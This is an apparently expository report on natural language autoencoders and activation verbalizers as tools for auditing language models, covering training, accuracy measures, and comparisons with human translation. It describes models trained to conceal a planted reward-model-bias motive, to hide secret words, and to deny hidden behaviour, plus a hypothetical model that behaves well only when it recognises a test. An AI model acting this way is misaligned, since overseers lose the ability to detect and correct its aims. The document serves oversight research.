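Drift measures how far the verbalizer's word probabilities have moved from those of an earlier version, usually the warm-started one, and β sets how heavily drift is penalized. The penalty discourages the two models from developing a private code, which could give good reconstructions without being readable English. In some early runs without a warm start, the verbalizer's text became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

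Claude's summaries for the warm start are guesses about what a model would attend to, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these summaries introduce unknown biases.

### Fraction of variance explained

Researchers report an NLA's accuracy as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error ÷ average squared distance of activations from their mean)

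If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.50 from their mean and the reconstruction error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The FVE is 0 for an NLA that always outputs the mean activation and 1 for one that reconstructs every activation exactly. It is typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start, and the finished NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8. FVE measures how well activations are reconstructed, so an FVE of 0.70 does not mean that 70 percent of the statements in a description are true.

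A typical reading has a few short paragraphs, and the last one is about the token the activation came from. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to continue a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The reading from the end of that line, before the model had written anything, described an upcoming joke or rhyme about a rabbit, and the model then ended its own line with "rabbit". The reading also quoted a sentence that was not in the prompt, about wearing a white jacket.

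An auditor can also use the reconstructor to steer the model by editing English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the reading to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead.

Training an NLA takes a lot of compute. The reinforcement stage for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours.

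### The model that answered in Russian

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic researchers noticed that early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. With no specific theory to test, they would have found it hard to design a probe or choose a question for an activation oracle.

Researchers ran an NLA over a conversation in which the model had switched to Russian. From early in the prompt, the readings described the user as someone whose first language was really Russian. These references to Russian began before the word "vodka", a possible cue, appeared in the prompt. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

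They then examined five conversations that had each ended in a different language. In each, the language the model would use appeared in the readings well before the model started its answer, while other foreign languages rarely did. A verbalizer that inserted language names at random would not have produced this pattern.

The model seemed strongly inclined to infer from ordinary English that the user was a foreign speaker, so the researchers suspected a fault in its training examples. Someone might have translated the users' prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, which would teach a model to guess the user's "real" language from slight cues. They searched the training data and found such examples.

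The researchers used the readings to decide where to look, and the training data then gave them evidence that didn't depend on the NLA. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would have tested the cause more directly. An outside auditor with the same readings but no access to training data could have reported only a suspicion.

### Finding a planted motive without the training data

The case of the Russian answers was a success that the researchers chose to publish, so it does not show how often the method works. To test that, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the planted objective from Marks and colleagues' auditing game.

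The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training had included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One bias favoured recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so. In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, AI agents could uncover the model's hidden motive with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same documents, but failed when the autoencoder's training data did not include those documents. The autoencoder may have served mainly to search for incriminating text.

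This time the researchers trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on general text that did not include the invented documents. They built the NLA from the target, as an auditor would with a commercial model. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the target using different combinations of conversation, the NLA, the sparse autoencoder and searches of the training data. To count as a success, the agent's report had to show that the target had learned that its odd habits exploited documented biases in reward models, not just list the habits. Another model graded the reports, after two of the researchers had compared its grades with their own on 22 of them.

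Agents that had a natural language autoencoder (NLA) but no access to training data succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of runs, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Agents without an NLA succeeded in less than 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the target model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found NLA readings that linked the habit to known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the motive behind them.

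NLAs also helped when agents could search all the training data. But when agents could search only the general training text, which contained the invented documents, searching worked so well that NLAs added nothing. Agents with the full data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages of training and missed the documents.

An NLA therefore improved the odds considerably, but a single run still failed at least 85 percent of the time. At a 13 percent success rate, ten independent runs would have about a 75 percent chance of including at least one success. The auditor would then have ten reports, most of them wrong, without knowing which were right. NLAs also barely increased the number of odd habits the agents found, so they seem more useful for explaining known habits than for discovering new ones.

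### Open description or targeted question

In the bank's case, the auditor could ask an activation oracle whether model B represents a request as a test. This is the question the regulator cares about, but it also suggests an answer. A verbalizer can output "yes, because the customer is called Jane Doe" just because that sounds likely. An NLA receives no question, so if its description mentions a test, that is stronger evidence. However, its few paragraphs may cover other matters and never mention the test.

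Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found two problems with the activation oracles they trained. Slightly rewording a question raised or lowered scores by about 10 percent. The oracles also produced confident but made-up answers. When asked about a model's response to a request for ways to bypass electronic locks, one oracle produced an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers used a single, narrow set of training questions, which probably made both problems worse.

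Zhao and colleagues combine the two approaches. One model tries to reconstruct the original text from the activation, without access to the questions. A separate model then answers the questions using only that reconstruction. The auditor can read the reconstruction to check whether it supports the answers.

One test of the two-stage method used one-sentence medical summaries that gave a patient's name, age, sex and complaint. Question-answering verbalizers invented a false name in 87 to 99 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for the two-stage method. The two-stage method recovered the right name only 3 percent of the time and mostly left names out, but for an audit, an omission is usually less harmful than an invented detail. It got the patient's sex right in just 70 percent of cases, no better than answering without the activation, while the question-answering verbalizers were almost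 always right. Many of its reconstructions were also very repetitive.

An auditor can reasonably begin with open-ended descriptions, then ask targeted questions about what they suggest. The auditor should ask the oracle each question in several wordings, and should also ask it about activations for which the correct answer is known to be no.

### Which layer to read

The NLA that exposed the planted motive read a layer just before the middle of the model, which the researchers chose because previous work had located the concept of reward-model bias there. Another NLA, trained at their usual depth of two thirds of the way through the model, often mentioned individual biases but never the concept that connected them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have previous work to show which layer to read.

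The best layer to read from depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues generally recovered the source text better from later layers. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. For six of the words, an NLA revealed the secret more reliably from an early layer than from the later layer it was trained on.

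Their solution is to give the verbalizer activations from many layers at once. For Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, they supplied activations from 28, while the reconstructor still rebuilt only one layer's activations. This NLA recovered those six words more often than the single-layer version and did about as well or better on the other tests. An auditor who has only a single-layer NLA should at least try it on activations from other layers before concluding that the model does not represent something.

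### Which tokens to read

An NLA produces one reading per token, and most readings are irrelevant to an auditor. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) generated 4.7 million readings from four open models to find out which tokens deserve attention, in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. Their transcripts covered lies, secret words and prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in a model's input to divert it from its task. A language model judged whether each reading was about the threat its transcript covered.

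In one comparison, a simple ranking based on the layout of the conversation beat the best single signal out of 13 computed from the target model, such as its uncertainty about the next token, in 12 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. The ranking used only a token's position and the part of the conversation it belonged to, such as the user's message, the reply or the formatting tokens between them.

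The researchers then used the layout ranking to choose 5 percent of the tokens in each transcript to read. On one of the two prompt-injection datasets, these tokens produced at least one relevant reading 99.5 percent as often as reading every token did, compared with 76.1 percent for randomly chosen tokens. For secret words, the figures were 95.8 and 59.4 percent. On the other injection dataset, random choice did equally well because most readings were relevant. The ranking did less well on lies, at 81.3 percent, because the evidence was spread across the conversation.

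Overseers should not treat these figures as detection rates, because a relevant reading may still be false. An auditor who wants several readings to agree also needs to read more. When the researchers required three relevant readings per transcript, the figures fell from 99.5 to 78.5 percent and from 95.8 to 56.8 percent. Their transcripts were short, with medians between 74 and 264 tokens, so 5 percent amounted to about 4 to 13 readings. They had also trained the ranking on labelled examples of the same threats.

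An auditor could start with the formatting token that opens the model's reply. Bazzani and Mossing found mentions of secret words far more often there than elsewhere, and in the planted-motive experiment, mentions of reward-model bias were also most frequent there. The bank's auditor might read that token, along with the customer's name and the account number. If the auditor suspects that the model invented a fact, the invented words are a better choice.

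### Covering a long transcript

Anthropic's NLAs generate about 500 tokens for every activation, so reading every activation in a 10,000-token transcript would produce 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. An AI agent's record of one task can easily exceed 10,000 tokens.

Instead of skipping tokens, an auditor can average the activations of neighbouring tokens and read the average. With windows of 64 tokens, 157 readings would cover the whole transcript. Bazzani and Mossing found that the effect of averaging depends on how widely a model spreads the information. Secret words, which were concentrated at one token, became harder to recover as the window grew. Signs that a model had made up a missing fact extended across the whole invented passage, so they became easier to find until the window was wider than the passage.

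Training an NLA partly on averaged activations improved its recovery of secret words from wide windows. The auditor could use such an NLA to scan the whole transcript in wide windows and then read individual tokens in the passages that look important. But the scan would probably miss a signal at a single token, so the auditor should read the openings of replies separately.

### The improved recipe, and when to stop training

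Bazzani and Mossing's November 2026 recipe combines the multilayer input with two other changes. The verbalizer also receives a summary of activations from earlier in the text, combined using learned weights. In a brief final stage of training, a language model compares the descriptions with the text and rewards true claims over false ones. This stage made claims about the text substantially more accurate, but it made the NLA somewhat worse at detecting concepts that the researchers had injected by steering. When they applied the reward throughout training, the verbalizer learned to avoid errors by being vague.

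The combined method beat the original on most of the researchers' tests. Mossing works at Anthropic and helped develop the original method. The results come from one fairly small model, but the researchers have released their code, so others can check whether the gains hold on other models.

Several tests used tasks an auditor might face. In one group, the NLA had to bring out information that Qwen3 could not reliably report, such as the period a prose passage came from or the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen3 answered more accurately from the NLA's readings than from the text. The much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did well from the text alone, so readings of a frontier model would need a harder test.

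All the scores rose during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, the NLA kept getting better at revealing secret words and injected concepts, but it got worse at identifying historical periods and the technique the model had used to solve a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. These two scores probably fell because training rewards whatever helps rebuild the activation, and a detail that is important to an auditor may help very little with that. A developer that supplies an NLA with a high FVE therefore hasn't shown that it suits the audit. The auditor should test several saved versions on tasks similar to those in the audit.

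In another test, the NLA had to reveal whether a misleading hint had caused Qwen3's wrong answer or whether the model would have given it anyway. Results did not improve after the early rounds, either with more training or with the new recipe. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. They cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and similar methods were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. The regulator's question about model B is also about what a model would have done in other circumstances, so the auditor would still have to settle it by steering or by changing the prompt.

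### Reading a fine-tuned copy

Developers update their models often, and a bank may train its own version of a model. Building a new NLA for each version could cost more than the rest of the audit.

Torrielli and colleagues tested whether an existing verbalizer still works after a model is fine-tuned. They took 12 fine-tuned models, each trained to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow", and applied the original models' verbalizers to them unchanged. The secret word appeared in the readings at 14 to 27 percent of tokens. In passages that were identical for all three words and contained none of them, the model's own secret appeared in the readings at 12 to 25 percent of tokens, and another model's secret at no more than 2.8 percent. The verbalizer must have been using the activations, since these passages gave no clue to the secret.

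Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their NLAs carry over well between versions of a model, though they did not study this closely. Training a model to hide one word changes it only slightly, but months of further development may change it much more. Before reusing an NLA, an auditor can measure its FVE on the new version. A sharp drop would show that the verbalizer no longer fits. Even if the FVE is stable, the verbalizer could still miss whatever the update added.

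## How this differs from translating between human languages

A verbalizer seems to do a translator's job, turning something an overseer cannot read into ordinary English. Courts have long had to rely on translations they cannot check themselves, and they have rules for doing so. The bank's regulator could apply the rules about people to an audit of model B with little change. But most ways of checking a translation would not work on a verbalizer's output, because they depend on things that do not exist for activations, such as a person who knows both languages.

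### What courts ask of interpreters and translators

The European Union's Directive 2010/64/EU gives people who face criminal charges a right to an interpreter, and to written translations of essential documents, if they do not understand the language of the proceedings. The quality must be good enough to keep the proceedings fair, so that suspects know the case against them and can defend themselves, but the directive sets no error rate. Suspects can complain if the quality falls short. Member states pay for interpretation and translation whatever the outcome of the case, and must try to set up registers of independent, qualified translators and interpreters.

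The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida expects its contract interpreters to be complete and accurate, "without altering, omitting, or adding". U.S. Courts' *Federal Court Interpreters Reference Card* lists nine standards, including impartiality and reporting anything that impedes the work. Federal certification requires an examination that measures performance against set criteria, according to a U.S. Courts glossary. The South Dakota Unified Judicial System's *Interpreter Code of Ethics* requires interpreters to tell the court immediately if they have any reservation about their ability to complete an assignment. Even between human languages, such rules leave a lot to judgement, and Viezzi, in *Rules of Professional Conduct*, describes the ones on accuracy as "inherently fuzzy".

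ISO 17100, the international standard for translation services, requires someone other than the translator who is competent in both languages to compare the translation with the original.

Someone who depends on a translation therefore has several possible safeguards:

- a second bilingual, who compares the translation with the original;
- parallel texts, which already exist in both languages and show how others translated a phrase;
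- the speaker, who can explain what they meant;
- back-translation, in which another translator turns the result back into the original language;
- neutrality, so that the translator gains nothing by favouring one side.

A human auditor can be neutral, pass an examination and report doubts, as an interpreter can. A verbalizer is not required to flag doubts, and its guesses can read as fluently as facts, so the auditor has to add the caveats.

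### No second bilingual

A reviser can spot a translator's mistake because the reviser understands the original sentence. Nobody understands an activation in that way. The auditor can get a second reading from another verbalizer, but if the two verbalizers agree, similar training may have led them to the same guess.

W. V. Quine considered a human version of this problem in *Word and Object* (1960), in which a linguist studies a language that no outsider has ever learned. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word could also mean undetached rabbit parts, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, because whenever one of these is present, so are the others. Pointing does not help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate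 "the same", and a different translation of that phrase would make the rival meaning fit again. Quine concluded that several translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers were disposed to say and still conflict with one another, and that no further fact would make one of them right.

The auditor's problem is usually milder than the translator's. If every test-like prompt the auditor has tried contains placeholder names, "model B recognises a test" and "model B recognises a placeholder name" fit the evidence equally well. The auditor can separate the two readings by writing test-like prompts without placeholder names and ordinary prompts with them. Quine's indeterminacy would remain only between readings that predict the same behaviour in every situation, and a regulator deciding whether to allow payments doesn't need to choose between those.

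### No parallel texts

Translation software learns largely from documents that exist in two languages, but there are no such documents for activations. The summaries that Claude wrote for the first stage of NLA training are a substitute, but they pair each activation with another model's guess about what it contains.

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, tried to translate without bilinguals or parallel texts. They trained software agents to cooperate by sending each other lists of numbers. In one game, two cars that could not see each other had to reach their goals without colliding. People played the same game using words. A list of numbers and a phrase counted as translations of each other if they would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the sender's situation. The measure of a bad match was

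mismatch = average over contexts of Σ *p*(situation | numbers) × log [*p*(situation | numbers) ÷ *p*(situation | phrase)]

The mismatch is a sum over the situations the sender might be in. It is 0 when each situation is as likely given one message as given the other. The translator picks the phrase with the smallest mismatch.

Andreas and colleagues decided against matching messages by what the listener does, because that can favor false translations. In their example, one language has a name for each of three shapes, while the other only has words for "few sides" and "many sides". The listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" according to the shape's size. Translating "hexagon" as "many sides" gives the listener the most accurate idea of the shape, but only the false translation, "few sides", guarantees that the listener pulls the right lever. A verbalizer rewarded whenever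 overseers made the right decision could likewise learn to give false descriptions.

The method did well when the agents were naming colours, but the driving game was harder. A simulated human listener used the translations to identify which of two situations a car's message came from, and was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random translations and 77 percent for messages written by people.

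Activations are probably even harder to translate. Training had shaped the cars' messages to inform a listener, but an activation is only an input to the rest of the model's computation, so it need not contain anything resembling a statement. Andreas and colleagues could also compare the cars with people in the same situations, but no person does the work of one layer of a language model, so there are no human phrases to match with its activations.

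### The speaker is part of what is audited

A translator who is unsure of a sentence can ask the speaker. An auditor can also ask model B why it refused, but must then audit the answer too. Many of the AuditBench models, for example, had been trained to deny their hidden behaviour.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for preferring an NLA to a follow-up question when looking for evaluation awareness. The model may answer the question dishonestly. It can also reread the whole conversation and connect signs of a test that it had not connected when it first replied. Because a verbalizer receives only one activation, they speculate that it has less opportunity to add such conclusions.

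Even an honest speaker can be wrong about their own choices. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe an experiment in which Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces and sometimes secretly handed them the other one. Many did not notice and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers could detect the mistake because they had a separate record of the original choice.

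In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Donald Davidson asked what an interpreter can do without such help. The interpreter needs to know what people's words mean to work out what they believe from what they say, but also needs to know what they believe to learn what the words mean. Davidson started by assuming that speakers are mostly right about their surroundings and mostly consistent, which philosophers call the principle of charity. If a man tends to say "Es regnet" when it is raining near him, the sentence probably means that it is raining.

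An auditor needs some charity too. If a reading implies that a capable model places New Orleans in France, the auditor should doubt the reading before doubting the model. Herrmann and Levinstein's condition that a belief-like state should track the truth rests on a similar assumption. But an auditor who is charitable about a model's aims assumes what the audit is supposed to find out. An auditor who always preferred the reading that made model B's conduct most reasonable would report that it refuses because the owner has not consented, even if that were not the reason.

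### Two kinds of reporter

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, describes how training could produce a translator with this bias. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and its owners watch through a camera. The system includes a model that predicts what the camera will show. Thieves might take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture looks normal to the owners. The model may still represent the theft internally.

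The owners train a reporter, which reads the model's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can only train it on cases where they know the answer. Training could produce two quite different reporters:

- A direct translator works out what the model knows and says it.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the camera would believe, and says that.

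A direct translator and a human simulator give the same answers as long as people are right about the training cases. Their answers differ when someone has tampered with the camera, which is when the owners most need the truth. Christiano and colleagues considered many training strategies, and for each one they described a case in which it might still produce a human simulator.

Verbalizers trained on questions with known answers run this risk directly. If the people who labelled the bank's examples thought every refusal was about consent, a verbalizer could get a perfect score by repeating that belief. The main stage of NLA training gives a verbalizer less incentive to imitate people because it rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation, and what a person would believe may leave out information needed for that. The final stage that Bazzani and Mossing added could bring back some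 of the risk because it rewards claims that the text supports, which someone reading the transcript would also accept.

### Back-translation and the objection to it

Back-translation lets someone who reads only the original language check a translation. An NLA applies the same idea to an activation. The reconstructor acts as the back-translator, and FVE measures how closely its output matches the original activation.

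The method has a weakness even between human languages. The French word *librairie* means a bookshop, but learners often translate it as "library". If the back-translator makes the same mistake, "library" turns back into *librairie*, and the French matches perfectly even though the English is wrong. An independent back-translator would probably write *bibliothèque* and expose the error. The two halves of an NLA are not independent, because they train together. Training rewards them for using words in any way that helps rebuild the activation, even if English speakers don't use the words that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the reconstruction objective requires a description to be readable, or even related in meaning to what the activation contains.

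Šekrst and Geld argue that successful reconstruction shows that a description identifies an activation, but not that the description is true. Suppose a description contains two claims, that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim to find the right activation. If so, deleting the second would not change the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would matter only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt activation. They compare this to a witness who describes a suspect well enough for the police to pick him out, which does not establish what he did on the night in question.

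A false description can even be enough on its own to identify an activation. Suppose the bank's verbalizer had learned to write "the customer is a retired sea captain" whenever model B recognised a test, and the reconstructor had learned to turn that phrase into the right activation. The invented figures below show how three descriptions of the same state might score if the average squared distance between activations and their mean were 0.50.

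| Description | Reconstruction error | FVE | True of model B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model recognises a test | 0.12 | 0.76 | Yes |
| The customer is a retired sea captain | 0.12 | 0.76 | No |
| The model refuses because the owner has not consented | 0.12 | 0.76 | No |

An auditor would spot the sea captain by checking the transcript, which mentions no such person. The claim about consent is more dangerous because it fits the transcript and is what everyone hopes to hear.

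### How far the tests on NLAs answer the objection

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by shuffling the points in NLA descriptions, paraphrasing the text, or translating it into French before passing it to the reconstructor. A code that depended on word order or on particular English words should have failed. FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow as training went on. This is good evidence that the descriptions convey information through their meaning.

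The translation test catches codes hidden in a description's wording, but it misses a falsehood that survives translation. If "a retired sea captain" is a false description, then "un capitaine de marine à la retraite" is false too, yet a reconstructor that reads French could still turn it into the same activation.

Two other changes did lower FVE substantially. One compressed each description to two or three sentences, and the other rewrote it to be coherent, which included removing claims that contradicted each other. The researchers attribute the drop to lost information. That is plausible, but at least one of any two contradictory claims is false. If removing such claims makes reconstruction worse, some false claims may have been helping reconstruction.

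A better defence is that the warm start and the penalty on drift keep an NLA's descriptions close to readable English. The reconstructor also starts as a language model, so it already associates the word "test" with tests much more than it does "sea captain". A wholly arbitrary code is therefore unlikely. The errors are usually close to the truth, as when an NLA described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning a particular source that it did not mention.

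Near misses are also the errors that reconstruction is worst at catching. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting true claims worsened reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones, though the trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld read this as a sign that the reconstructor responds to closeness, and that true claims help more because they are usually the closest. They also point out that all the claims in this test were about the text the model had read. The test therefore didn't cover what the model was doing with that text, which is what the regulator wants to know.

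Interventions are a stronger reply because they test a description against the model's behaviour. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions that rewarded even numbers, and it usually gave an even number when a user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered the model with the resulting difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, while steering in a random direction had less effect. The researchers had not added a request for odd numbers, so the description had identified something that influenced the model's choice.

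Šekrst and Geld accept that much, but they say the state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards a particular output, all of which could respond to the edit in the same way. They make the same point about evaluation awareness, which appears less often in NLA output when researchers make the prompts more realistic. A state that only detected artificial-looking prompts would change too.

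How much this matters depends on the decision being made. If model B refuses unauthorised transfers only when a prompt looks artificial, it may make them for real customers, whether or not it has anything like a belief that it is being tested. That risk is enough for the regulator to withhold approval. A court deciding whether the model had deceived its testers would need more evidence than reconstruction or steering alone could provide.

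Šekrst and Geld also object that the usual advice, to treat readings as hypotheses and confirm them in another way, fails for hidden aims because nobody has the true answer for a commercial model. This seems too pessimistic, because an auditor can test a reading without the true answer by using a prediction that could fail. They suggest such a test themselves, in which the auditor edits one claim in a description and checks whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it does not, the score gives that claim no support, and the auditor should mark it as unverified. If it does, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two rebuilt activations and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim implies.

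### Concepts with no human word

Translators sometimes come across a word with no equivalent, such as the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a kind of cosy companionship. They can explain it at length because they know what it means. An auditor may find that a model uses a concept no person has, so the auditor can't rely on already knowing what it means.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that this will happen often, because people and machines divide up the world differently. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol partly with a move that surprised experts, and Hewitt and colleagues say nobody yet understands the general idea behind it. People can learn some machine concepts, however. Schut and colleagues (2023) found chess concepts in the program AlphaZero that were new to people, and taught them to four top grandmasters.

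Hewitt and colleagues want researchers to coin new words for such concepts, because a familiar word encourages people to assume that the concept is familiar too. When OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" in 2017, the name suggested that the model divided texts into positive and negative as people do. Calling it "sentiment-M", for machine, would have reminded readers that the model's concept might differ from the human one. The bank's auditor could likewise use the name "test-like-B" and define it by the prompts that produce it and what happens when the auditor suppresses it.

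One objection to coining new words is that a long description in ordinary language can always replace them. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but reply that people would struggle to talk about buildings if they had to define "house" every time. In an audit summary, the long description has an advantage, because an overseer would have to look up a term like "test-like-B". New words are probably most useful in the auditor's own notes and the technical part of a report, where they keep a convenient label from being treated as a finding.

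*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can explain a new word. The researchers added a word to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, and trained only the numbers that represent it. For one word, the training examples had the form "Give me a ___ answer" followed by a one-sentence answer. The researchers then asked Gemma what the word meant, replaced the word with that explanation, and measured whether the model behaved the same way. In the table, 0 percent is Gemma's usual behaviour and 100 percent matches the training examples.

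| What the new word stood for | New word | Gemma's explanation | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Gemma's explanations usually worked, but even those that worked were not always accurate. One explanation of the word for wrong answers described truncated sentences, missing words and a "digital shrug", but did not mention the factual errors that the training examples were designed to contain.

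In a stranger case, the researchers trained a word to produce single-sentence answers, then asked Gemma for synonyms. One of its suggestions was "lack". When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger Google model, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

"Lack" is a real counterpart to the sea captain. It is an ordinary English word that affects models in a way no human reader would guess. Gemini's reaction suggests that a separately trained reconstructor might share the private meaning, so using one would not always expose it. Both models come from Google, which may explain some of the overlap. An auditor who finds an odd word recurring in a verbalizer's output should therefore test its effect before dismissing it as noise.

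### A verbalizer built from the audited model

The European Union's directive calls for registers of independent translators, and a court would be unlikely to accept a defendant's close relative as an interpreter. With AI models, Li and colleagues found that the best verbalizer for a model is often a copy of that model, so the most capable verbalizer may be the least independent.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a verbalizer that starts as a copy of the model will struggle to describe states the model itself cannot put into words, such as the trigger for a planted behaviour. The verbalizer may also inherit training that taught the model to deny something.

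An NLA can also pass on knowledge inherited from the model it was copied from. In the planted-motive experiment, the NLA began as a copy of a model that had already learned about reward-model biases. When those biases appeared in its output, they could in principle have come from its weights and not from the activation it was given. The auditor can check by giving the NLA's verbalizer activations from a similar model without the planted motive. If reward-model biases still appear in the output, they come from the verbalizer.

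Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer copied from a model might report honestly even when the original model would not, because its training rewards it for putting as much of the activation as possible into words. The planted-motive experiment gives this some support. The target model had been trained to conceal its motive, but the motive still appeared in some of the readings from an NLA built from that model.

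An auditor can reduce the problem by adding a verbalizer built from an unrelated model. This may lose little accuracy, since Zhao and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model to read Llama's activations about as well as a Llama reader did. If both verbalizers describe test recognition in model B, inherited habits are a less likely explanation. If only the copy does, the unrelated model may just be a worse reader, so the auditor needs a further test. Either way, the auditor should tell the overseer which model the verbalizer came from and whether the developer or the auditor trained it.

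### Where an auditor is better off than a translator

An auditor with white-box access can repeat an observation exactly, but a court interpreter cannot. A witness asked to repeat a sentence may be tired or remember the previous question, and cannot return to the same state of mind. The auditor can save a model's activation at the moment it starts to refuse a request, then run the model from that point as often as necessary. The auditor also has more control over the input. The linguist in Quine's thought experiment had to wait for another rabbit to appear to test a translation of the word "gavagai", while an auditor can produce 500 versions of a request that differ only in the customer's name.

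The auditor can also check the verbalizer in ways that no court could check an interpreter. Suppose the auditor runs it 20 times on one saved activation, and 18 of the descriptions mention that the model recognized it was being tested. The auditor then substitutes an activation from an ordinary request and runs it 20 more times. If 17 of the new descriptions also mention a test, the verbalizer mostly produces that description whichever of the two activations it is given. If only one does, its descriptions depend on the activation, though they could still be wrong about what the activation does in the model.

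An auditor can change a model's internal state and watch what the model does next, whereas a translator cannot remove one thought from a witness and repeat the question. The auditor's advantages over a translator depend on access to the model. An auditor who receives only a file of saved activations can read them repeatedly and make substitutions but cannot run the model again, and so is closer to a translator working on a text whose author is dead.

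## Testing a reading before relying on it

Suppose a verbalizer receives an activation from the moment model B starts to refuse a transfer, and writes: "The assistant suspects a safety test. The customer, John Smith, looks like a placeholder." The customer's name is Jane Doe. The auditor has to decide whether the wrong name discredits the claim about the test, and whether that claim adds anything to what the transcript already shows. Even if the claim is true and new, the suspicion may have had no effect on the refusal.

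Starting with the checks that require only the transcript and the reading makes sense because they take little effort and rule out many readings. The later checks require a running model, and some also require permission to alter its activations.

### Whether the text alone would have been enough

A placeholder name is visible in the transcript, so a language model without access to the activations might produce much the same reading. To check, the auditor runs an input-only baseline, which gives such a model only the transcript and prompts it to describe what the audited model was representing. If its output contains the same claim, the claim may still be true, but the reading adds no evidence beyond the transcript.

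In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on simple facts, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport, that earlier researchers had used to show that verbalizers work. Each verbalizer received the target model's activations and a question. For the baseline, the same model received the question and the original text instead of the activations. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens.

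| Source of the answer | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA, given activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes, given activations | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Same model, given only the text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The scores are averages over six kinds of fact. Neither verbalizer beat the baseline, even though Patchscopes produced one answer for each layer of the verbalizer and the researchers gave it credit if any of those answers was right.

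Li and colleagues then tested one possible explanation, that a verbalizer works out what the prompt said and answers from general knowledge. They trained a model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations, then had an ordinary copy of Llama answer the questions from the reconstruction alone. The average score was again 0.64. This inversion test shows that verbalizers could work this way, but doesn't prove that they do. The two-stage method from Zhao and colleagues reconstructs the text on purpose, so it is unlikely to reveal anything the text does not.

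In a further experiment, Li and colleagues tested verbalizers on facts that only the target model had learned. They made up people with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes, then trained the target, Llama, on their biographies. When the attributes fitted common associations with the person's name, LatentQA named the right country 72 percent of the time. After the researchers shuffled the attributes so that names no longer gave a clue, it was right 3 percent of the time. Its answers still matched the unshuffled attributes better than the ones the target had learned. With invented names and invented attributes, both verbalizers scored zero on every question, even though the researchers had confirmed that the target had learned the answers.

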